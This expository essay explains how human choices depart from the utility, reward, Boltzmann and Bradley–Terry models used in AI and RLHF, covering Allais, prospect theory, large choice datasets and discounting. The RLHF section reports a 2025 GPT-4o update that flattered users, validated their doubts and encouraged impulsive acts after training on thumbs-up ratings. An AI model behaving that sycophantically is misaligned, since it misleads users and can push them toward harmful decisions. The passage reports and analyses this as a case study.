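# How human decision making differs from the utility and reward models used in AI

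## Utility, reward and choice in AI systems

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from human choices or make choices on a person's behalf. A recommender uses a person's past viewing to pick the next film, and companies train chatbots on people's judgements of which answer is better. To infer what people want from what they choose, designers need a model of how people decide, and they usually take one from economics. This model assumes that each person has a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, and that she picks the option with the highest average score, apart from random errors. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error, a reward function plays the same role by providing the score that the agent learns to accumulate. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have found that people depart from the economic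 model in regular patterns.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives a simple example of how an algorithm can misread a person's preferences. A simulated diner goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. An algorithm that assumes near-optimal choice infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. But she may prefer the café and give in to temptation when her route takes her close to the donut shop. The paper's algorithm, which allowed for this kind of temptation, put the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59. Three meals could hardly support a strong conclusion, but this result favors the opposite preference from the standard inference on the same data. A recommender that relied on the standard inference would keep sending her to the donut shop.

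### Expected value and expected utility

The economic model began with gambling. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal proposed that a gamble is worth its expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A coin flip that pays either 50 or 150 dollars has an expected value of 100 dollars, so under Pascal's rule a person should value the flip and a sure 100 dollars equally. Most people prefer the sure 100 dollars, and the philosopher Lara Buchak remarks in *Decision Theory* that this preference does not seem irrational.

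Daniel Bernoulli's answer, in 1738, was to average something other than money. He took the utility of a person's total wealth, and suggested the logarithm as the formula for it. Expected utility is then the same sum as expected value, with each payoff *x* replaced by its utility *u*(*x*):

$$EV=\sum_i p_i\,x_i \qquad\qquad EU=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Under the logarithmic formula, if someone owns nothing else, going from 100 dollars to 150 adds 0.41 to her utility, while going down to 50 subtracts 0.69. The curve is concave, meaning it flattens as wealth grows. Anyone with a concave utility function prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. She values the coin flip between 50 and 150 dollars the same as a sure 86.60 dollars, so she would give up 13.40 dollars of average payoff to avoid the uncertainty, and that willingness is her risk attitude. A person with the same curve and 10,000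 dollars in the bank would give up about 12 cents.

Bernoulli's formula also gives a plausible value for the St Petersburg lottery, where Pascal's rule does not. The lottery pays 1 dollar with probability 1/2, 2 dollars with probability 1/4, 4 dollars with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible payout adds half a dollar to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, so under Pascal's rule people should pay any finite price for a ticket. With logarithmic utility, the ticket is worth 2 dollars to someone with no other money.

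Ordinary caution about money is therefore compatible with expected utility theory, and an experiment that shows only such caution does not count against the theory.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Bernoulli used the same utility function for everyone, but people plausibly differ, and few could report their own function. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover a person's utility function from their preferences between gambles, which decision theorists call lotteries.

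The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. A scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Two travellers' utilities also can't be compared without further assumptions, because Cardiff may delight one traveller and be only the least bad option for the other.

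The procedure works only if her preferences are consistent in the ways that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in four axioms. Completeness means that she can compare any two gambles, either preferring one or finding them equally good. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Continuity implies that she would accept some small enough risk of death for ten dollars, as people do when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

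The independence axiom is the one that has caused most of the trouble. It is the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which of them she prefers. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain it with food. Suppose that someone prefers an apple to a banana. Offer her two coins of equal weight: one yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, the other a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Independence requires her to prefer the apple coin, however the coins are weighted towards heads or tails. The chocolate is common to both, so it should make no difference. In symbols, for any probability *p* above 0 and below 1,

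$$A \succsim B \iff pA+(1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB+(1-p)C$$

where the curved sign means "is at least as good as, in her view".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as she does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem applies only to people who obey the axioms, and many do not. For example, people commonly violate independence when choosing between the gambles that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. A person who does obey the axioms chooses as if she had calculated expected utilities, but the theorem does not imply that she actually calculates anything.

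If a person's preferences break one of the theorem's axioms, no utility function over those outcomes ranks gambles the way that person does. A learning algorithm that tries to infer the person's utility function will still return one, but it will describe someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms. Describing the outcomes in more detail can sometimes make the preferences fit the theory. For instance, the disappointment of missing a near-certain prize can be counted as part of the outcome, but the algorithm would then need information about that disappointment.

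Philosophers also disagree about what a utility function is. Buchak distinguishes psychological realists, who think utility is something in the mind, such as strength of desire, from formalists, who think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. A realist can hold that a person who breaks the axioms still has a utility function but acts on it badly. For a formalist, she has no utility function, so there is none for a machine to discover from her choices. Several disputes about how AI should treat people's departures from the axioms stem from this difference.

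### From utility to reward

AI researchers adopted the economists' theory more or less unchanged. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, call expected utility the "de facto theory of rationality" in AI, where designers encode the behaviour they want in an objective function and build an agent to maximise its expected value. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists several names for utility in AI, including reward function, value function and objective function. A loss function is utility with the sign reversed, so the system minimises it.

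Bernoulli's gambler chooses once, but most artificial agents act many times. In reinforcement learning the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a reward, finds itself in a new state and acts again. Its aim is to make the discounted sum of rewards as large as possible on average:

$$G = r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for every step of delay. To plan, the agent needs to know how good each state is, given that it will act well from there on. Richard Bellman's equation, from the 1950s, defines that value in terms of the values of the states that may come next:

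$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state *s* is the immediate reward *R* of the best action *a*, plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. The sum over next states is an expected utility, with *V* in place of *u*.

Suppose a delivery robot can either leave its parcel at a depot for an immediate reward of 10, which ends the job, or drive two steps to the customer and collect 15 there. The calculation works backwards from the customer's door, which is worth 15. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the point one step before the door is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, and the decision to drive on is worth 0.9 × 13.5 = 12.15. This is more than 10, so the robot drives on. If γ is 0.8, driving on is worth only 9.6, so the robot uses the depot.

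A discounted sum of rewards assumes more than the four axioms do. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, put forward the reward hypothesis, on which the maximisation of expected cumulative reward captures everything that people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues asked what preferences would have to be like for this to be true. They applied the four axioms to whole histories of observations and actions, which yields a utility for each history. One could define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step brings, but the agent might then have to remember its entire past to compute the reward. A reward that depends on the latest step alone, which is what reinforcement learning normally uses, needs a fifth axiom. It amounts to the equation

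$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *t* is a step and *h* the history that follows it. A first step may shrink the difference in utility between two continuations, but it may not reverse it. Plenty of reasonable people would fail this test. A diner who prefers dessert to coffee when she has skipped the starter, and coffee to dessert when she has not, breaks the axiom. The designer can repair this case by recording the starter as part of the state, provided that he knows the starter matters.

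*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) reached a closely related result. Preferences that ignore the past yield a reward for each step and a multiplier on the future, and only a stronger constraint yields a plain sum of rewards. Even the result with five axioms allows the discount factor to vary from step to step, which *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes as a caveat because the traditional setup keeps it constant. Modeling a person with a reward function therefore assumes more than that she has a utility function, and using a constant discount factor adds an assumption about how she weighs the future.

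### Inferring reward from choices

So far the designer has supplied the reward function and the machine has worked out what to do. Reward inference runs the other way: the machine sees what a person does and works out her reward function. When the evidence consists of demonstrations, researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning. In its Bayesian form the algorithm starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function *R* and updates it on the observed choices:

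$$P(R\mid \text{choices})\;\propto\;P(\text{choices}\mid R)\,P(R)$$

The first factor on the right is a model of human decision making. It gives the probability that someone with reward function *R* would have made the choices this person made. The algorithm needs this model, and if it describes the person incorrectly, the inferred reward will contain errors as well.

The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality. It makes the probability of choosing an option grow exponentially with its reward:

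$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

The rationality parameter β determines how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one option has a reward of 2 and the other 1. At β = 0 she chooses at random, 50% each. At β = 1 she picks the better option with probability *e*²/(*e*² + *e*¹), or 73%. At β = 3 the probability is 95%, and it approaches 100% as β grows. One of several justifications for the model comes from Ortega and colleagues, who treat a parameter of this kind as the degree of rationality of an agent that cannot inspect all its options.

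With two options, the prediction depends only on β times the difference in reward, so adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing. Rewards of 2 and 1 at β = 3 give the same predicted behaviour as rewards of 6 and 3 at β = 1. An observer therefore cannot tell from these choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

The model also allows only one kind of mistake. Errors are more common when the options are close in value, but for any β above zero the better option is still the more probable choice, so the model can't represent a person who usually chooses the option she values less. This is why it fails for the diner. If she chooses donuts two times in three, the best-fitting Boltzmann model at β = 1 puts the reward of donuts 0.69 above that of the café, and more data of the same kind would only make that estimate more certain. Evans and colleagues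 mention the smoker who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict that person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

### Learning reward from comparisons

Chatbot developers face the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's comparisons of answers. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert explains that this is practical because people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

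The process starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers. People then see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Some interfaces ask for degrees of preference (Anthropic's early one had an eight-point scale), but in practice almost everyone reduces the result to a chosen and a rejected answer. Developers next train a separate network, the reward model, to assign every answer a score *r* that fits these verdicts. The formula that links scores to verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is the Boltzmann model for two options with β set to 1:

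$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Here *A* is the chosen answer, *B* is the rejected one, and *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are their scores as answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a 1 and the rejected answer a 2, the formula assigns the human's choice a probability of 27%, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. If the scores were 2 and 1 instead, the probability would be 73%.

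The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI published this description after problems with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model, released on April 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The company had made several changes at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. But ratings can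 favour agreeable answers because a user may press thumbs-up when an answer pleases her, and the training process counts the click as evidence that the answer was good.

Lambert thinks that the theoretical basis of RLHF is weak throughout. He argues that the field relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern to justify a single numerical reward, although essentially none of their conditions hold. Labellers' preferences drift, depend on context and framing, can be intransitive in complex cases, and have many dimensions that the reward reduces to one number. The last objection is weaker than the others, because a utility function can weigh many features of an answer against each other without breaking any axiom, just as a house buyer trades off price against size. Instability and intransitivity are more serious objections, but experiments are needed to show whether people's preferences really have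 these properties.

### Three uses of utility theory

Economists, philosophers and engineers all write that an agent "maximises expected utility", but they mean different things by it. A psychologist or an economist may use the theory to describe how people choose, in which case a good experiment can refute it. A philosopher may use it as a standard for how people ought to choose, and evidence that people fall short of the standard does not by itself refute it. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). An engineer may use it to specify a machine. The specification does not describe people, so the test is whether the machine does what its designers and users want. Naudé suggests that AI systems may resemble the rational agent of economics more closely than people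 do. That is a fair point about specifying machines, but it does not support the theory as a description of human psychology.

Reward inference combines these uses. The algorithm adds noise to a standard of rational choice and uses the result as a description of a person. The reward function it infers then serves as a machine's specification. Buchak uses a separate term, the interpretive use, for inferring a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences, and the algorithm does a mechanical version of this. A critic may dispute either the description or the standard without disputing the other.

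The RLHF training process has an explicit numerical target, but the finished language model need not maximise any utility function. Training used the reward to adjust the model's parameters, and in ordinary use the model generates text without using the reward model. Its choices between gambles may or may not satisfy the four axioms, so researchers have to test whether they do. Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, someone can construct an objective that the policy maximises. Calling a language model a utility maximiser is therefore informative only if one can state the function in advance and use it to predict choices the model has not yet made.

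## How people choose between gambles

The independence axiom is easy to test. An experimenter offers someone two gambles, changes a part they share, and offers the choice again. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented such choices to economists at a Paris conference, and their answers conflicted with expected utility theory. The audience dismissed the result as an irregularity, but it later became the best-known evidence that the theory fails to describe how people choose.

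### Allais's two choices

Each of Allais's choices has a safer option and a bolder one.

| | Safer option | Bolder option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. If someone who chooses this way has a utility function *u*, her first choice means that (in millions)

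$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)+0.89\,u(1)+0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0)$$

Her second choice means that

$$0.10\,u(5)+0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)+0.89\,u(0)$$

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides leaves

$$0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)$$

This reverses the inequality from the first result, so no utility function fits both choices. Caution can't explain the pattern either, because people would take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times, depending on how cautious they were.

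Each gamble can be treated as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, 89 of the tickets pay a million under either option. In the second, the same 89 tickets pay nothing under either option. In both choices, one option pays a million on each of the other 11 tickets, while the other pays five million on ten of them and nothing on one. The independence axiom requires people to ignore the 89 tickets their decision can't affect, and so to choose the same option both times, but most people don't. Allais thought that both choices were reasonable and that the axiom was at fault. Whether people would change their choices once they saw the conflict is a separate empirical question.

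The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same reversal in 1979 with much smaller prizes, in an experiment that Jason Collins works through in his online notes on behavioural economics. The first choice was between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most participants (82%) took the certain 2,400. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500. This time, 83% chose the 33% chance of 2,500. The majority's first choice implies that 0.34 *u*(2,400) is greater than 0.33 *u*(2,500) + 0.01 *u*(0), and the second implies that it is smaller.

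The common-ratio effect is another violation of the axiom, in which a person's preference between two gambles reverses when both probabilities are divided by the same number. Suppose someone prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, she must still prefer the gamble for 3,000, because dividing both sides of an inequality by four doesn't reverse it.

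The examples above all include a certain prize, but preferences can also reverse without one, so a liking for certainty does not fully explain the reversals. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) cites an experiment by Prelec in which most respondents preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. When both options also carried a further 32% chance of $20,000, most preferred the one that included the $30,000.

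### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory changes both parts of the expected utility formula. It replaces the utility of total wealth with the value of a gain or loss, measured from a reference point such as what the person has now. It also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which rise steeply near zero and near certainty and slowly in between.

The 1992 paper gave formulas for both. The value of a gain or loss *x* is

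$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\[2pt] -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar of gain or loss matter slightly less than the one before. The factor 2.25 expresses loss aversion: losing 100 dollars hurts 2.25 times as much as winning 100 dollars pleases. The weighting function is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

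with γ equal to 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor of reinforcement learning.) For gains, a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.055, 50% gets 0.42 and 99% gets 0.91.

When a gamble has several prizes, the theory applies *w* cumulatively, starting from the best prize. The best prize gets the weight of its probability. Each lower prize gets the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the total weight given to better prizes.

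These formulas reproduce the 1979 reversal. Take the value of 2,400 as the unit, so that 2,500 is worth (2,500/2,400)^0.88, or 1.037. The certain option is worth 1, and the risky option in the first choice is worth

$$w(0.33)\times 1.037+\big[w(0.99)-w(0.33)\big]\times 1 = 0.346+0.578\approx 0.92$$

The theory therefore predicts that people take the certain 2,400. In the second choice, the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth *w*(0.33) × 1.037 = 0.346 and the 34% chance of 2,400 is worth *w*(0.34) = 0.339, so the theory predicts a narrow preference for the 2,500. The chance of winning differs by one percentage point in both choices, but going from certainty to 99% lowers the weight by 0.088, while going from 34% to 33% lowers it by only 0.005.

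With the same parameters, however, the theory does not reproduce Allais's original choices. If one million has a value of 1, five million has a value of 5^0.88, or 4.12. The theory then predicts the bolder option both times, because that option is worth 1.49 against 1 in the first choice and 0.768 against 0.195 in the second.

The error here comes from the value curve, not the weighting function. The 1992 weights produce Allais's pattern whenever five million is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as one million, which is plausible for someone whose life the first million would already transform. Expected utility cannot produce the pattern at all, because if winning nothing has a value of zero, five million would have to be worth both less and more than 1.1 times one million. The figure of 4.12 times comes from extending a nearly straight value curve to millions of dollars, when Tversky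 and Kahneman had fitted it to the choices of 25 graduate students over amounts of at most $400. They themselves trusted the general shape of the curves more than the estimates. A designer who copied the published parameters into a financial adviser could therefore mispredict its clients' largest decisions even if the theory is right.

### Risk attitudes and losses

The experiment behind those parameters used a long series of choices between a gamble and various certain amounts, which showed what each gamble was worth to each student. The median answers for gambles over $100 included these:

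| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | worth $14 for certain | worth $78 for certain |
| Losing $100 | as bad as losing $8 for certain | as bad as losing $84 for certain |

In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, students valued a long shot at more than its expected value of 5 dollars, as lottery players do, and a near-certain win at less than its expected value of 95 dollars. They would have paid extra to remove a small risk of loss, as insurance buyers do, but when a loss was likely, they preferred gambling to accepting a slightly smaller certain loss. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of it.

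In this experiment, students who were more cautious than others about gains tended to be less cautious about losses of similar likelihood, though the correlations were weak. The correlations were close to zero for gains and losses of different likelihood, and the researchers concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. An algorithm that estimates one risk attitude per person from choices between gains would therefore have little basis for predicting how that person handles losses. The students' answers were also noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between their answers to the same gamble in different sessions. This suggests that human choice includes random error of the kind the Boltzmann model assumes, as well as the regular departures.

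Tversky and Kahneman measured loss aversion by asking students how large a win would make a 50-50 bet acceptable. The median answer was $61 when the possible loss was $25, $202 when it was $100, and $280 when it was $150.

This kind of reluctance is hard to explain with a concave utility function. Collins describes an experiment that offered wealthy people an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Among a private bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, 71% refused. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and $10 million would value that bet at about $24.99, one cent less than its expected value.

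A more sharply curved utility function could explain the refusal, but the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that it would also imply more caution about large bets than almost anyone has. Collins illustrates the argument with a person who, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The next 150 dollars are then worth no more to her than the last 100 she already has, so each new dollar is worth on average at most two thirds as much as each of those 100. She would also refuse the bet if she were $250 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least another third over the next 250 dollars, and by another third over every 250 after that. However much she won, the gain would therefore be worth at most five times as much to her as her last 100 dollars. Losing $500 would take away at least that much value, so she would have to refuse any even bet that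 could lose her $500, even if the prize were a billion dollars.

In prospect theory, people refuse small, favorable bets because a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. Unlike an explanation based on expected utility, this does not imply that they would also refuse bets with very large prizes. Caution about money can therefore be evidence against expected utility when the stakes are small and the person is wealthy.

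### How robust the findings are

The choices in these experiments are often hypothetical, and people might think harder if they had money at stake. According to Tversky and Kahneman, experimenters have found all the major violations of expected utility, including Allais's pattern, the common-ratio effect and loss aversion, both with and without payment. They cite an experiment by Colin Camerer with several hundred participants, in which those who played their gamble gave essentially the same answers as those who did not. But the payments are usually small relative to people's incomes, so this evidence is stronger for modest sums than for life-changing ones.

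Expertise seems to weaken the effect without removing it. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a version of Allais's problem that depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. In the first choice, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a gamble that could pay $75,000, $25,000 or nothing. Both options paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points. When Tversky and Kahneman removed that shared payment, 77% preferred the option that could pay $75,000. Of the managers, 53% made both of these majority choices, which together violate independence. In 2005 the economists John List and Michael Haigh found that professional traders violated expected utility less often than students did. A model fitted to students may therefore overestimate how much professionals depart from expected utility.

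Researchers disagree more about the cause of Allais's pattern than about its existence. Elif Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues (2021) tested whether people want certainty or want to avoid winning nothing. They added a third choice in which both options carry an 89% chance of $8 million. In one option, the remaining 11% pays $1 million. In the other, it is split into a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Neither option guarantees a fixed amount, but only the second can pay nothing. The results supported the explanation that people want to avoid winning nothing, and the effect of certainty was not statistically significant. Prospect theory can accommodate this because its cumulative weights put extra emphasis on a gamble's worst outcome.

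Other results count against prospect theory. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum broke Allais's problem into smaller steps and found that people's choices depend on how a gamble is written. Two separate 5% chances of a prize are the same as one 10% chance, and prospect theory gives them the same value, but his participants responded as if they differed.

Loss aversion is also disputed. Eldad Yechiam has questioned the original evidence for it, and David Gal and Derek Rucker have made stronger objections. Collins, who reviews the dispute in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, says he is sceptical of many behavioural findings but not fully persuaded by these critics. The figure of 2.25 is the median for 25 people, and the theory does not require it to be a universal constant.

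### Unknown probabilities

All the gambles so far had stated probabilities, which is rare outside laboratories and casinos. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with equal numbers of red and green balls and the other with red and green balls in unknown proportions. He reported that people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins.

This preference, called ambiguity aversion, would be inconsistent if a person acted on a definite probability for each colour. Preferring the first urn when red wins means that she thinks the chance of red in the second urn is below one half, and preferring it when green wins means that she thinks the same of green. The two chances would then add up to less than one. A different utility function can't remove the inconsistency, because it lies in the probabilities.

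Tversky and Kahneman report, however, that people often prefer a bet on a subject they know well to a matching bet on pure chance, even though only the chance bet has clear odds. A model of a person's choices therefore has to represent the source of her uncertainty as well as the amount.

### Learning theories of choice from large datasets

Until recently, influential papers tested theories of choice on a few dozen problems, which theorists often picked because they thought expected utility theory would fail on them. Such problems can refute a theory, but they don't show how often it fails. An engineer who needs to predict people's choices may prefer to train a standard learning algorithm on a large number of human decisions, an approach that *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) discusses, but the early datasets were too small for this.

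The choices13k dataset filled this gap. It contains 13,006 problems, drawn at random from a large computer-generated set. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes how workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, made 242,879 judgements, with an average of 16 people per problem. Each worker saw 20 problems and earned 75 cents plus a tenth of the winnings from one of them. *SimBench* (2025), which uses the dataset to test language models, gives an example. Machine A pays $26 with a probability of 95% and otherwise takes away $1. Machine B pays $21 with a probability of 95% and otherwise pays $23. Machine A has a higher expected value ($24.65 against $21.10), but machine B carries no risk of a loss.

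Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 of the problems to compare families of theories. For expected utility, they trained a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the choices, instead of assuming a formula such as the logarithm, and used the Boltzmann model to turn expected utilities into choice probabilities. For prospect theory, the network learned the probability weights as well. They then removed more and more restrictions, until the last network could use all the information about both gambles in any way. They tested every model on problems left out of its training data. The table gives the share of problems in which a model favoured the same gamble as most of the participants.

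| Model | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with the best utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with the best value and weighting functions | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |

Prospect theory is less than one percentage point more accurate than expected utility at predicting the majority's choice. This is compatible with Allais's result, because few randomly generated problems lead the two theories to different predictions, and many have one gamble that is plainly better. The learned weighting function also overweighted small probabilities much less than earlier studies had suggested. Expected utility with a well-chosen curve is a reasonable approximation for predicting which of two random gambles most people will take. But agreement with the majority is a coarse measure, since a model can correctly predict the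 more popular gamble and still be far off on how many people choose it. Peterson and colleagues relied mainly on the error in predicted proportions.

On that measure, the largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Expected utility and prospect theory both value each gamble by itself and then compare the results. The Bradley–Terry model in RLHF treats chatbot answers similarly, giving each one a score that doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with. The result for gambles gives developers a reason to check whether people's judgement of a chatbot answer also depends on the other answer, though it doesn't prove that it does.

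The unrestricted network predicts choices well but is hard to interpret, so Peterson and colleagues also built the mixture of theories, which has two value functions and two weighting functions. The model shifts between them according to features of both gambles, such as the largest and smallest payoffs. One value function shows clear loss aversion, and one weighting function overweights small probabilities, so both ideas from prospect theory still describe choices in some problems. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reached a similar result by searching for formulas instead of training networks. On 8,931 of the problems, the search recovered expected utility and prospect theory, and the most accurate formula it found combined prospect theory's curves with a direct comparison of the two gambles' advantages.

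These results all come from one dataset. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether such results carry over to another. They trained one network on choices13k and another on a laboratory study of students at two Israeli universities. Each network did much worse on the other's data than on its own. The laboratory network's squared error, for instance, was about five times as large on choices13k as on new problems from its own study.

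Participants in the laboratory and in choices13k differed most when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues give an example of this, which economists call stochastic dominance. One gamble pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and the other pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. The first gamble offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose the second. In the laboratory, typically between 84% and 100% of responses favoured the dominant gamble, while in choices13k the share ranged from 62% to 97%.

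Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers had chosen less carefully than the laboratory participants. They took the laboratory network's predictions, assumed that 27.6% of the online workers guessed at random, and made the choices of the rest less decisive by multiplying the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing one gamble over the other) by 0.62. If 95% of the students would choose a gamble, the adjusted network predicts that 76% of the workers would. The adjustment closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the networks trained on choices13k. This means that a theory learned from choices13k partly describes how carefully people answer online questions for small sums. The result doesn't prove that over a quarter of the workers were guessing, and Thomas and colleagues note that laboratory participants often ignore instructions too.

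In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds are proportional to β, so multiplying them by 0.62 is the same as lowering β by 38% while keeping the person's rewards the same. A system that learned from the online workers' choices but assumed the students' β would infer that the workers cared less about the difference between the gambles, when they may only have been paying less attention.

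## How choices change with time, alternatives and the question asked

People also depart from the usual reward models when no gamble is involved. A preference can reverse as a date gets closer, when someone adds another option, or when an experimenter asks for a price instead of a choice.

### Time

The delivery robot described earlier multiplied a reward by the same factor for every step of delay, which economists call exponential discounting. Suppose a person does this with a factor of 0.97 per day. To her, 100 dollars today is worth 100 and 120 dollars in a week is worth 97, so she takes the 100. If both payments move back by 30 days, they are worth 40.1 and 38.9, and she still prefers the 100 dollars. Delaying both payments equally multiplies their values by the same number, so it never changes her choice.

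Many people do change their choice. Hyperbolic discounting allows for this by making value fall quickly over the first days of delay and slowly after that. In one version, an amount *A* that arrives in *D* days is worth

$$V=\frac{A}{1+0.05\,D}$$

In this case, 100 dollars today is worth 100 to her and 120 dollars in a week is worth 88.9, so she takes the money today. But 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 40 and 120 dollars in 37 days is worth 42.1, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. She will change that plan if she can, because the two payments become equally attractive when the smaller one is 15 days away, and after that she prefers the smaller one.

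Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein looked for such reversals in 1995 by offering people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. As both rewards came closer, 34 of the 36 participants switched to the smaller one. The evidence for money is more mixed than this result suggests. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) found little sign of reversals when people divided payments between dates, but when people scheduled tedious work, they postponed more of it once the day arrived.

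No constant discount factor fits the person in the example, because her choice today requires a daily factor below 0.974 and her choice for next month requires one above it. Giving each calendar date its own factor doesn't help, because her impatience depends on how far away the date is. An algorithm given only her advance plans will infer that she is patient, and one given only her choices on the day will infer that she is impatient. The algorithm that Evans and colleagues tested used hyperbolic discounting to represent the donut-shop diner's temptation.

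### Do individuals have cyclic preferences?

A reward function gives each option a number, so it implies transitivity, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Prospect theory implies transitivity too, because it gives each gamble a value. A person whose preferences really do form a cycle, with C preferred to A, would therefore be a problem for nearly every model in use.

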